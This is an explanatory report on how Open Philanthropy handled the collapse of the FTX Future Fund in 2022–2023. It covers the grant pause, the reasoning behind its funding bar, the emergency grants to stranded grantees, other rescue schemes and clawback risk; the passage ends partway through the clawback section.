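# Open Philanthropy's response to the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, 2022 and 2023

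## The two funders and the events of November 2022

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed from the fortunes of FTX's founders, stopped work the same week. It was less than nine months old but already a major funder of work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, on preventing catastrophic pandemics, and on building the community that studies such problems. Open Philanthropy, which had supported the same kinds of work for years, was now the largest remaining funder. Over the following months it paused most of its new grants in the field, took applications from people who had lost their funding, and developed a stricter standard for what it would support.

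Much of this work rests on longtermism, which the philosopher William MacAskill defines in the post *‘Longtermism’* as the view that having a good influence on the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes a concern with effects thousands or even millions of years from now. Grantmakers who hold this view are mostly interested in catastrophes that would wipe out humanity or permanently spoil its prospects, since few other events could matter for so long.

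### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Open Philanthropy does not own the money it directs, although people often call it a foundation. Its staff look for giving opportunities, investigate them and recommend grants, which another body, usually the Good Ventures Foundation, then makes. Good Ventures has no employees, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, and Tuna and Moskovitz fund most of the grantmaking and cover the running costs. So when Open Philanthropy sets a budget, it is largely deciding how fast to spend one couple's wealth. The couple intend to give away virtually all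 of it within their lifetimes. When their assets lose value, as they did steeply in 2022, there is less to give, and money granted this year is not available for a better grant in ten years.

Open Philanthropy divided its giving into two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) covered global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research, and policy work on issues such as foreign aid. The longtermist portfolio, which Open Philanthropy renamed Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) in 2023, had three programmes: risks from advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and the growth of the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

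Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy jointly with Holden Karnofsky throughout 2022, reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it had recommended more than $650 million in grants that year, up from about $400 million in 2021. He put the split of its giving through 2022 at roughly 70% for GHW and 30% for longtermist work. These figures suggest that longtermist grants in 2022 came to something like $200 million. This is a rough estimate, because the 30% is an average over all giving up to that point and longtermist spending grew in 2022.

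Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures for most of its history, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), and the new name accompanied a push to advise many more donors. It issued all its 2022 and 2023 decisions under the name Open Philanthropy.

### The Future Fund

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022 as an arm of the FTX Foundation. Its money came primarily from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who had set out at 20 to earn as much as he could in order to give it away. Three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead was chief executive, and the rest of the original team was Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. At the launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned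 to distribute at least $100 million in its first year. It added that it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion, which its donors could afford, if enough good projects turned up.

Four people cannot closely review a billion dollars' worth of projects in a year, so the fund's main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving that could grow very large. It also monitored how much staff time each one took.

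The fund's preferred method came to be regranting, in which a funder gives outside people or organisations a budget and lets them choose the grants. A pilot with 20 people began in February, and in April the fund expanded it to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. A further group of recommenders had no budget but could suggest grants, and the staff gave their suggestions some deference. The staff checked each proposed grant mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually replied within 72 hours. They also paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants.

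The FTX Future Fund hoped that a hundred regrantors with different acquaintances would hear of projects that a small office would miss. In June the fund reported that most of the regrants went to opportunities it would not otherwise have known about (FTX Future Fund, 2022). One regrantor had come across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and recommended a grant so that Leach could work on biosecurity policy full time. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a pending offer from a law firm. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June.

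The open call was more conventional. Anyone could apply during the three weeks from 28 February, and the fund accepted 4% of the more than 1,700 applications it received. The staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the usual circles, but mostly did not. The applications they liked came largely from people already in the field or in the effective altruism community. Reading all the applications was also slow, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar granted.

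The staff found the remaining grants themselves. These were few and large, and included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own longtermist grants. By mid-June the totals were as follows.

| Way of granting | Grants and investments | Total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | about $380,000 |
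| Staff-led | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million |
| All | 262 | about $132 million | about $500,000 |

(The three parts come to slightly less than the total because the fund gave rounded figures, and in one place it put the open call at $27 million.)

Grant sizes were very uneven. Of the 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000 and totaled only about $2 million, while 41 grants of $500,000 or more made up $109 million. A funder that wanted to replace most of the money would have needed to look at a few dozen projects, but helping most of the people would have meant looking at a couple of hundred, many run by people the established funders may never have come across. The Future Fund had itself assumed from the start that other funders would pay for most of the best staff-led grants if it did not.

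The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). In about six months, a new organisation with a handful of staff had awarded almost as much as Open Philanthropy was probably giving to longtermist work in a year.

### Grants promised and grants paid

Totals of this kind count awards, which are promises of money that may be paid months later or in instalments over several years. Kahn gives the example of Building a Stronger Future, a separate foundation of the Bankman-Fried family, which had awarded $5 million to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica received a first instalment in February 2022 and expected the others in April 2023 and April 2024. When FTX failed, the foundation put both remaining payments on hold.

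An award can also go unpaid for reasons unrelated to bankruptcy. The Future Fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on global problems, whose trustees turned the offer down after carrying out their own checks. The fund paid nothing. The total of the fund's announced grants therefore overstates both what it had paid and what its grantees later lost.

The effect on Future Fund grantees depended on how much of their money they had received by November 2022. An organisation that had been awarded a grant but not yet paid lost funding it might already have relied on to hire staff. One that had received half could carry on for a while. Even a grantee paid in full had reason to worry, because a bankrupt company's estate may try to recover money the company paid out before it failed, known as a clawback. All of these were stranded grantees, in the sense that their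 Future Fund money, promised or received, was gone or in doubt.

### The collapse

The trouble became public in the first days of November, when the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, FTX's sister company, had a balance sheet that leaned heavily on FTT, FTX's own digital token. On Thursday 10 November the Future Fund's team resigned. FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November. (Kahn dates the resignation to the Friday as well, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, was already reporting it early that morning as Thursday's news.)

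The original four and Avital Balwit, who had joined during the year, signed the resignation letter. They wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses behind the fund. They thought it likely that the fund would be "unable to honor" many existing commitments, but gave no sum and no list of the grants at risk. They offered grantees an email address and promised to answer questions as best they could, but only as private individuals who no longer worked for the fund. Grantees had nobody left to ask who could authorise a payment.

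A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023 of defrauding FTX's customers and investors of billions of dollars, and he received a 25-year prison sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

### What a funding bar is

When one funder fails, others in its field have reason to raise their funding bar, the lowest value for money at which they will still make a grant, even if they lost no money themselves. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) describes how a funder with perfect information would find its bar. It would list every grant it could make over the next fifty years, rank them by the good each would do per dollar, and set aside money for them in that order until the money ran out. The last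 grant it could afford would mark the bar.

An invented example shows how the bar moves. A funder has $7 million and knows of five projects.

| Project | Cost | Units of good per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | 12 |
| B | $3 million | 9 |
| C | $2 million | 7 |
| D | $3 million | 5 |
| E | $4 million | 3 |

Suppose a second funder pays for B. The first funder can spend its $7 million on A, C and D, and its bar is 5. If the second funder disappears, the first does the most good by paying for A, B and C, because B ranks above C and D. Its bar rises to 7, and D loses its grant even though D is as good as before and the first funder's budget has not changed. If the first funder's assets then shrink and leave it with $5 million, it can pay only for A and B, and its bar rises to 9. Open Philanthropy faced both changes within a year, but in the opposite order. Its assets fell first,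 and then the Future Fund's grantees needed a new source of money.

A single organisation can be above the bar for some of its funding and below it for the rest. Berger and Favaloro imagine a charity that researches malaria treatments. Its first $10 million might do 2,000 units of good per dollar and its next $10 million only 500, because there are not enough specialists to hire. The decision depends on marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar would do, which may be far below the average for the dollars already spent. A small rise in the bar excludes many projects if many sit just above the old one, as Berger and Favaloro thought was true of the charities GiveWell recommends, but it makes little difference if most are far better or far worse than the bar requires.

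Open Philanthropy had a numerical funding bar for its health work. In July 2022, a grant had to do roughly 1,100 to 1,200 times as much good per dollar as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It had no such figure for longtermist grants, because their main benefit is a somewhat smaller chance of catastrophe, which is very hard to measure. Writing for Open Philanthropy on the day the Future Fund's team resigned, Karnofsky described the longtermist bar as general guidance to grantmakers about which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. That guidance dated from a time when the Future Fund was paying for a good part of the field, and Karnofsky could not yet tell how much it would have to change.

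## The pause on new longtermist grants

Open Philanthropy first responded late on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site, Karnofsky (2022) answered questions people had sent in since the trouble became public. He announced a pause on most new longtermist grants and explained why Open Philanthropy would have to raise its funding bar.

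### The reasoning

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX or related companies, so the collapse did not directly reduce what it could give. But Karnofsky reasoned that if the FTX Foundation stopped paying its grantees, Open Philanthropy would have to choose among substantially more projects and could fund only a lower percentage of them. It would then reject some projects it would once have funded, and might give less to some it had supported generously.

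The Future Fund had given out more than $190 million since February, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), and people expected it to supply as much as 40% of the effective altruism community's longtermist grants that year. If the full 40% were lost, the remaining funders would have to give two-thirds more to keep the total the same. The 40% was a forecast upper limit, so the real gap may have been smaller.

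One of two further reasons, both unrelated to FTX, was that Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta shares had lost value. Karnofsky added that press estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth made the situation look worse than it was, because they left out money already in foundations. He gave no total, and a reader, William Kiely, asked for one. Another reader could point only to the more than $3 billion that Good Ventures had held in June 2020.

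The longtermist community was also growing, and Open Philanthropy had been spending faster as it grew. Karnofsky expected both trends to continue. A growing field produces more projects worth funding each year, so the bar for grants would probably have risen even if FTX had survived.

All of this pointed to a higher bar, but Karnofsky did not know how much higher, or whether the change would affect many projects or relatively few. Approving grants under the old guidance risked spending money on projects that Open Philanthropy would soon turn down, while waiting would delay good projects. It chose to wait, for what Karnofsky hoped would be a month or so. He still expected it to spend billions of dollars on longtermist work over the coming decades.

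### What stopped and what continued

The pause applied to new commitments in all three longtermist programmes: AI risk, biosecurity and community growth. Calls for applications stayed open, but in most cases staff would not evaluate what came in. Karnofsky thought many of the applicants he was asking to wait a month would probably get their money within three months.

Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and provide whatever its core grantees needed to avoid damaging disruption to their work. Staff could also approve a new grant if it was urgent and seemed highly likely to clear the new bar, which had not yet been set. Karnofsky expected these exceptions to be mostly relatively small grants. He expected no immediate change to Global Health and Wellbeing, because the FTX Foundation had focused on longtermist causes.

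Karnofsky did not define "core grantees". If he meant organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported heavily, the exception did little for a group that had relied on the Future Fund for most of its budget. Such a group could ask for an urgent grant or answer a separate call for affected grantees, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. Some replies to that call might take longer while staff reconsidered the bar for funding.

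Despite the pause, Open Philanthropy dated at least twelve longtermist grants, worth about $16.7 million in total, to December 2022. Eight of them were for less than $250,000, which fits the exception for small grants. The largest, for $11.4 million, went to the Effective Ventures Foundation, the legal entity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. This grant looks like support for a core grantee. Staff may have decided on some of the twelve before the pause, or in the last days of December as it was ending.

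### How long the pause lasted

Open Philanthropy publicly announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, wrote that the pause had stopped applying about a month earlier, once a ranking of past grants had given staff enough guidance. That puts the end around the turn of the year, roughly seven weeks after the start. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that Open Philanthropy lifted the pause early in 2023. The two accounts agree if the pause ended in the first days of January, or if Berger was referring to the announcement.

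The pause ran a few weeks longer than Karnofsky had hoped. Going by Open Philanthropy's public statements, however, it lasted 81 days. Karnofsky said the difference came from the extra time it took to write about the decision publicly.

The most detailed accounts of waiting in these weeks come from people who had applied to a different funder, EA Funds, a group of smaller funds that support effective altruism projects and that also belonged to Effective Ventures. In early December a forum user named Markus asked, in *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*, whether one of these funds had stopped paying approved grants. A representative of High Impact Engineers replied that the group's grant had been approved in September. In mid-November the group learned that Effective Ventures had paused grantmaking and payments. It later signed a grant agreement, then heard that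 the money would be late again. Another person had applied in October for a job with a city's effective altruism group, which suspended hiring for lack of funds.

The head of EA Funds answered that it was still paying grants and assessing applications, but more slowly than usual. He suggested that people who had lost FTX funding could try Open Philanthropy's programme for stranded grantees. None of these applicants described waiting for Open Philanthropy. But EA Funds, an obvious alternative for anyone Open Philanthropy had asked to wait, was slow at the same time.

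Organisations with savings could survive a delay. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with 58 permanent staff, had enough in reserve to survive the Future Fund's end, but it would have to delay some of its most promising new projects until it found new funders. Its longtermism department had grown from three people to 19 during 2022. A researcher living on a single small grant would probably have been much less able to wait.

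### Should a funder spend more after a shock?

Readers began to argue with the plan the next morning. Jakob, a forum user, thought Open Philanthropy should increase its longtermist spending significantly for about a year. As Jakob remembered it, Open Philanthropy had always said that its longtermist giving was held back by a shortage of good projects ready to start. Now there were projects already under way that lacked money, run by people whom trusted grantmakers had vetted. Berger later confirmed that the size and number of good opportunities had been the main limit on longtermist spending.

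Jakob also wanted Open Philanthropy to act as an "insurer of last resort". When funding stops abruptly, founders face stress and possible damage to their careers, and some may leave the field or choose less ambitious projects. Potential future founders would be watching whether anyone helped.

James Ozden, another reader, replied that a grant from the Future Fund did not prove that a project deserved support now, because the fund had probably used a lower bar when much more money was available. He also doubted that temporary help would always lead to lasting funding. Technology shares were down, a year or two of slow growth seemed likely, and some projects might never find another funder. The Future Fund's checks on regrants were quick and light, which supports his point about the lower bar.

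Michael Dickens, a third reader, agreed with Karnofsky, Jakob and Ozden, whose three positions are compatible. In the invented example of a funder with $7 million and five projects, the funder's bar rose from 5 to 7 when the second funder disappeared because its budget stayed the same. It could have kept the bar at 5 by spending $10 million, enough for projects A, B, C and D. A funder with hundreds of projects to choose from can raise both its budget and its bar by smaller amounts.

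In the first year, Open Philanthropy mostly raised its bar for grants. It accepted that the Future Fund's end had left it with stronger opportunities at the margin, which was Jakob's main point. Yet its grantmaking on catastrophic risks did not increase much in 2023, when it expanded mainly by hiring. It may have held back partly because it lacked staff. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a post of 20 November 2022, had already questioned whether the team had enough capacity to evaluate all the extra projects.

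Will Aldred suggested taking the money from global health, since the balance between longtermist and global health giving had shifted so sharply. Jonathan Paulson asked whether Open Philanthropy had moved money from longtermism to global health when the Future Fund appeared. Tyler Johnston looked at its past grants and saw no sign of that. Jack Lewars thought there might be no need to move money, because he understood that every programme already had to beat the same standard. But Open Philanthropy had no numerical bar for longtermist grants, and so no common figure for comparing an AI project with a malaria programme. Readers were divided on Aldred's idea, which had an agreement score of −1 after 50 votes. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy had decided that autumn to review the split between its portfolios, but the review was to run through 2023, far too long to settle what to do during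 the pause.

### Should a bar that will fall later be lower now?

A reader posting as Denkenberger questioned whether the bar had to rise. If effective altruism kept attracting or producing billionaires, it might be right to keep spending at the 2022 rate or faster, despite the loss of FTX. Jakob generalized from this that a funder that can predict its bar will fall should probably lower it now.

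The rule is sound within limits. Suppose a funder's bar is 9 units of good per $1 million this year, and it expects a bar of 7 next year. If it saves $1 million, that money will do about 7 units of good at the margin, or 7.35 if it earns 5% in the meantime. The funder would do more good by spending the money now on projects it is turning down that would do 8. As it shifts spending from next year to this year, this year's bar falls and next year's rises, until an extra dollar does as much good saved as spent.

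Jakob wondered whether this made the bar a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. The match is not exact, because saved money earns investment returns. A martingale can still jump when there is news, and Jakob accepted that a large, unexpected shortfall had to raise the bar somewhat.

The disagreement was about whether the bar would rise or fall. Denkenberger's case depended on new donors. Karnofsky expected the community and its spending to keep growing, and by January the working assumption was that opportunities would grow faster than capital for the next few years. That would raise the bar further, and the same arithmetic would favour saving. Events up to early 2024 gave little support to the idea that the bar would fall quickly, since Open Philanthropy decided to keep it at the higher level even after recovering part of its investment losses.

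### Quick rescues and exit grants

Jakob also proposed that Open Philanthropy ask the former Future Fund team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, and plan to fund those, perhaps after further checks. Zachary Rudolph wanted a rapid evaluation of organisations that had received most of their money from the fund, because their employees would soon start looking for other jobs and could be very hard to get back or replace.

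This could have worked well for the staff-led grants, which made up more than half of the money the fund had awarded by June 2022. Beckstead had also run longtermist grantmaking at Open Philanthropy before the Future Fund, as another reader, Greg Colbourn, mentioned, so he would have had a good idea of its standards. The staff were probably less able to vouch for the regrants, which outsiders had chosen. And the staff could have named their best grants without knowing how many Open Philanthropy could afford. Open Philanthropy did take advice from the former team, and it included some grants from FTX-associated funders in the ranking that ended the pause.

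Ozden favoured exit grants of about three months to give people time to move to other work. Ozden argued that if the bottom 20% of the Future Fund's projects were not worth funding, funders should let them close, and that paying for another year would only delay the decision. Ozden admitted that this was easy for someone without FTX money to say.

An exit grant is kinder than a sudden stop and costs less than a year's support. But in November 2022, Open Philanthropy could not yet tell which projects should close and which only needed help until a longer grant came through. It could have avoided the problem by offering three months' money to every stranded project in its focus areas. Grants made in mid-November would have lasted until mid-February, by which time Open Philanthropy had its new guidance. The small projects would have been cheap to include because, although numerous, they made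 up only a tiny part of the Future Fund's total. The large ones would have cost far more, and some of that money would have gone to work Open Philanthropy would never have chosen to fund.

Open Philanthropy tried to soften the effect of the higher bar on organisations it already supported. In a reply to a reader's comment on Karnofsky's January post, it said it expected to discontinue more funding than usual, but generally in a way that gave organisations time to plan. Grantees stranded by the Future Fund's collapse had to apply, and Open Philanthropy judged each application against its rising bar, with some allowance for the value of stability and continuity.

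## Emergency applications from stranded grantees

Karnofsky wrote in a post on 10 November 2022 that Open Philanthropy would consider former FTX Foundation grantees in its focus areas alongside its other opportunities. On 16 November, it opened an application form for them. Most new longtermist commitments were on hold, but staff worked on these applications throughout the pause.

### Who could apply

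Open Philanthropy invited three groups:

- grantees who had never received some or all of the money the Future Fund had promised them
- grantees who had their money but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors
- grantees whose funding the collapse had disrupted in some other way

Open Philanthropy gave an example of other disruption: someone expecting a grant from an organisation that needed Future Fund money to make it. Longview Philanthropy, one of the Future Fund's grantees, made grants of its own, so the losses could reach people who had never dealt with the fund.

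Some readers were unsure who counted as wanting to set money aside. A staff member confirmed that organisations should apply if they were reluctant to pay employees with money that the bankruptcy estate might reclaim, or that might turn out to be morally tainted. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided how to treat such requests and warned applicants not to assume it would fund them.

The call covered the same three fields as the pause. When a reader asked about global health and animal welfare, a staff member on the Global Health and Wellbeing side replied that only a small proportion of the Future Fund's grantees worked in those areas. Open Philanthropy had already written to those that it knew of and that might suit its programmes. Anyone it had missed could use the same form.

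When another reader asked whether grantees with enough money to keep going for some months should leave the programme to people in urgent need, staff encouraged them to apply anyway. The extra applications gave Open Philanthropy a fuller picture of the damage, but staff had more to read and needed a way to decide which to read first.

### A short form and an order of priority

The form took little effort to fill in. According to Vael, a forum user who completed it early on, the instructions were to attach material already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new. The form had two boxes for describing the grant, one for under 20 words and the other for under 150, but both were gone when Vael opened it again later. Vael took the form to be a quick first step, after which staff would ask for details.

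People who had just lost their funding could reuse old paperwork instead of writing another proposal. This probably worked less well for regrants, because the Future Fund had approved them so quickly that recipients may have had little to attach. The old applications had also been written for a funder with a lower bar, so they might not address the questions Open Philanthropy now had to ask.

Applicants also stated how much the Future Fund had promised them and how much of that it had not yet paid. The sum of the unpaid amounts would have given Open Philanthropy an unusually good estimate of how much promised money was missing from the fields it funded.

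Staff gave priority to applicants who were short of time and whose work seemed highly likely to clear the new bar. If they were unsure about the bar, they aimed to reply by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks for applications that were not urgent, though they might need longer.

Six weeks from 16 November was 28 December, about when the ranking of past grants was ready. An applicant with a borderline project and some savings could hope for a decision based on the new guidance. A borderline project that would run out of money in a fortnight was much harder, because staff had to either guess where the bar would end up or wait and risk losing the team. The call also gave no timetable for applications that clearly fell short, although a quick refusal helps someone deciding whether to look for another job.

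### The standard

Open Philanthropy intended to judge these applications, like any others in its longtermist programmes, by whether the work was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. It expected to reject some, "possibly a sizeable fraction of them", because the bar for funding was rising. But it also planned to consider the benefits of stability and continuity, since the collapse had been so sudden.

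It did not specify how much continuity would count. Part of the allowance for continuity follows from the ordinary test of marginal cost-effectiveness. Suppose the bar is 7 units of good per $1 million, and two research groups with the same plan each ask for $1 million. A new group would spend a quarter of the money on recruiting and setting up, and would do 6 units of good with the rest. A stranded group has already paid those costs, so it could spend the whole $1 million on research and do 8 units of good. Only the stranded group would meet the bar, and it would not need special treatment to do so.

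This reasoning hardly applies to a grantee who was still waiting for a first payment and had not hired anyone. To favor such a grantee over an ordinary applicant, Open Philanthropy would have had to give some weight to the disruption itself, such as the harm to people who had turned down other work because of a promised grant. The mention of a "sudden disruptive event" suggests that it may have done so. Outsiders could not tell how much this would help a project that would otherwise have been rejected.

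### The offer to other donors

Open Philanthropy also invited other donors to help, through its own effort or another. For logistical reasons, it would reply only to donors who saw a serious chance of giving more than $250,000. In a separate forum comment, Open Philanthropy invited anyone giving six figures or more, which would lower the minimum to $100,000. A reader asked whether the $250,000 minimum still applied, but the thread contains no answer.

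According to the same comment, donors could contribute to Open Philanthropy's effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, which it would do only if the applicants agreed.

The choice greatly affected what a donation achieved. If a donor paid for a $300,000 grant that Open Philanthropy was going to approve anyway, the donation in effect gave Open Philanthropy $300,000 more to spend on something else. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this, describing such contributions as "effectively funging us" (from *fungible*, meaning interchangeable). A donor who trusted its judgement might have been happy with that. Forwarded applications gave donors more say and let them fund work that Open Philanthropy was likely to turn down. For a project just below Open Philanthropy's funding bar, an introduction to another donor could be the best outcome available.

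### Fifty grants in about six weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who had joined Open Philanthropy in 2016, handled much of the work on technical AI safety. She was known for research on how soon AI might transform the world and had never led on a grant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about three years later, she recalled that "hundreds and hundreds of people" had lost grants promised by the FTX Foundation or feared losing them. Open Philanthropy needed extra help, and Cotra had views on technical research. She made 50 grants in "maybe six weeks or so".

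Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, wrote that she had started grantmaking in October 2022 and "quickly ended up full-time handling FTXFF [FTX Future Fund] bailout grants". In a comment under the post, she put her start in November. She handled these grants until about late January 2023, when she began to run a more normal programme. That was about ten weeks after the call opened, so the 50 grants may have come in the busiest part of that period, with slower work before and after.

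Open Philanthropy had nobody leading technical AI safety grants full time when FTX failed. All three members of its earlier team, including Nick Beckstead, had left in 2021. In *AMA* (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), a public question session about a hiring round, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance programme, said it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to focus on grantmaking. Open Philanthropy therefore faced the Future Fund's collapse without several of the people who knew most about funding this kind of research, partly because some of them had left for the FTX Foundation and its Future Fund.

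Fifty grants in six weeks meant more than one every working day, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she had to decide very quickly and could not look far into any one project. The recipients were often academics and sometimes AI safety nonprofits. Many worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, or adversarial robustness, the study of how well models handle inputs designed to make them fail. She thought the grants were reasonable bets, but it bothered her that nobody had spelled out how a given line of research would lead to a technique, and how that technique would help prevent AI systems from taking over.

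Cotra thought that most of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants between 2015 and 2022 had relied on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. A grantmaker deciding on more than one application a day could hardly have done much more than that. The emergency applications therefore probably faced the usual standard, but that standard was less exact than the word "cost-effective" suggests, and a small change in the bar would have been difficult to apply.

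There is a good case for this approach. Cotra accepted that a fuller investigation takes a lot of time and may well leave the funder still uncertain and still wanting to diversify its grants. In November 2022, that delay would have hurt the applicants, who might have had to lay off staff while they waited.

Handling the emergency applications quickly left less time for other potential grantees. In November and December, an outside researcher sent Cotra a list of academics he thought Open Philanthropy should invite to apply. She was interested but too busy with the emergency applications to follow up. She later thought she should have contacted at least a few of them by about February. As far as anyone knew, these academics had lost nothing when FTX failed, so the emergency programme did not help them.

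Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the collapse had pushed her into grantmaking, and that she later took charge of the technical AI safety programme because she wanted to base its grants on a more developed view of the research.

### What is known of the results

The only exact sum in the published record is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recommended to support career transition plans for an unspecified number of individual Future Fund grantees. A career transition grant supports someone who is moving to new work, perhaps through study or a job search. It resembles the exit grants that Ozden had proposed, although Open Philanthropy did not say how long the money was meant to last. Open Philanthropy last updated the amount in March 2024, more than a year after the emergency work ended.

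The career transition money came to more than a third of what the Future Fund had awarded in grants below $50,000 by June 2022, so it could have reached a fair share of the people who lived on small grants. It was little more than half of one per cent of everything the fund had awarded by then.

Open Philanthropy listed each grant to an organisation on a separate page, and it appears never to have published a total for the call. About five months after the call opened, a reader asked in its discussion thread how many grants the programme had made, if any, and for how much, but the thread contains no reply.

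Cotra's 50 grants are therefore the best guide to the scale of the response. She was describing only her own work with technical researchers, so the total for all three fields was presumably higher. She estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in all of 2022. That figure includes grants recommended before FTX failed, so the emergency grants she made before the new year must have totaled a good deal less.

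The number of applications is also missing. Cotra's "hundreds and hundreds" refers to the people affected, some of whom will not have applied. Without a count of applications and refusals, nobody outside Open Philanthropy can work out what share succeeded, or whether it did turn down a sizeable fraction. Outsiders also can't check how many urgent applicants heard back in time. A single line giving the number of applications, the number of grants and their total value would have answered most of these questions.

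### Other emergency schemes

Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects and was itself a Future Fund grantee, opened a smaller scheme on 13 November, three days before Open Philanthropy's call. *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered Future Fund grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000. Nonlinear modelled the scheme on Fast Grants, which gave researchers money quickly during the Covid pandemic, and applicants could complete the form in under ten minutes. The money came from Nonlinear's operating budget, its founders and other donors, and Nonlinear said none of it would come from FTX.

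By 4 December Nonlinear had received about 40 applications and approved about ten of the most urgent, according to Minh Nguyen, an intern who worked on the scheme. Ten grants of under $10,000 each would total less than $100,000. Nonlinear gave priority to people in personal financial emergencies and to projects that would otherwise have to stop. About eight applicants needed an answer in less than a week, and one in less than three days.

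These applicants had a different problem from those Open Philanthropy was mainly trying to solve. Somebody who cannot pay next week's rent needs a few thousand dollars at once, and a funder can tolerate being wrong fairly often with grants that small. Mistakes cost more when the applicant is a laboratory that has lost two years of salaries, because it needs a far larger sum. Bridge funding could support a person until a larger funder decided, but it did not settle whether the project would survive. When Woods and colleagues closed the scheme, they directed people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

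Some grantees may have hesitated to apply to Nonlinear. Much of the discussion under its announcement was about anonymous allegations that it had mistreated former staff, which Woods disputed. The commenter who raised them thought it was fine for others to consider applying for the emergency money, but would not have done so personally.

In *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*, High Impact Professionals (2022) offered help finding work to people who had given up on a replacement grant. Grantees entered their background, interests and availability in a directory. Depending on what they agreed to, the organisation would send them suitable vacancies, pass their details to employers or publish their profile on its website. It planned to keep the sign-up form open until the end of the year.

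At least one employer, the educational video maker Rational Animations, publicly expressed interest in hiring scriptwriters, illustrators and others as contractors. It had funding until at least about March, but could not promise quick decisions and advised anyone who needed a job fast not to wait for its answer.

In April 2023 Sarah Levin asked how many people the service had placed. High Impact Professionals answered the next day that it did not know. It had shared the list with many interested organisations but had not heard who was hired, and a survey would be expensive. It hoped to run one later in the year.

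## Money already received and the risk of clawback

Grantees whose Future Fund money had arrived before November 2022 still had reason to stop spending it. FTX's bankruptcy estate might claw it back to repay the people FTX owed. A research group that had received money for a year's salaries might spend it and then have to repay money it no longer had.

After receiving many questions about clawbacks, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, Molly Kovite, published an explainer, *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, on 14 November 2022. It contained only general information because Kovite could give legal advice only to Open Philanthropy. Kovite expected the bankruptcy to take years and doubted that many people were in a good state to make big decisions that week.

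### How an estate recovers past payments

FTX's filing covered 134 companies, whose assets together made up the bankruptcy estate. The estate had two main ways to recover payments.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, a period that began in about mid-August 2022 for FTX. Such claims exist because a failing company may pay one favoured supplier in full and leave nothing for the others. The estate can take that payment back even if the supplier did nothing wrong. Kovite thought the estate would probably ask anyone paid in that period to return some or all of the money.

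A reader who had spoken to lawyers noted that preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another pointed out that demand letters are cheap to send, so the estate might well ask for money it could not win in court. Preference claims are difficult for the estate partly because they only cover payments on an existing debt. An instalment due under a signed grant agreement might count, but a simple gift probably would not.

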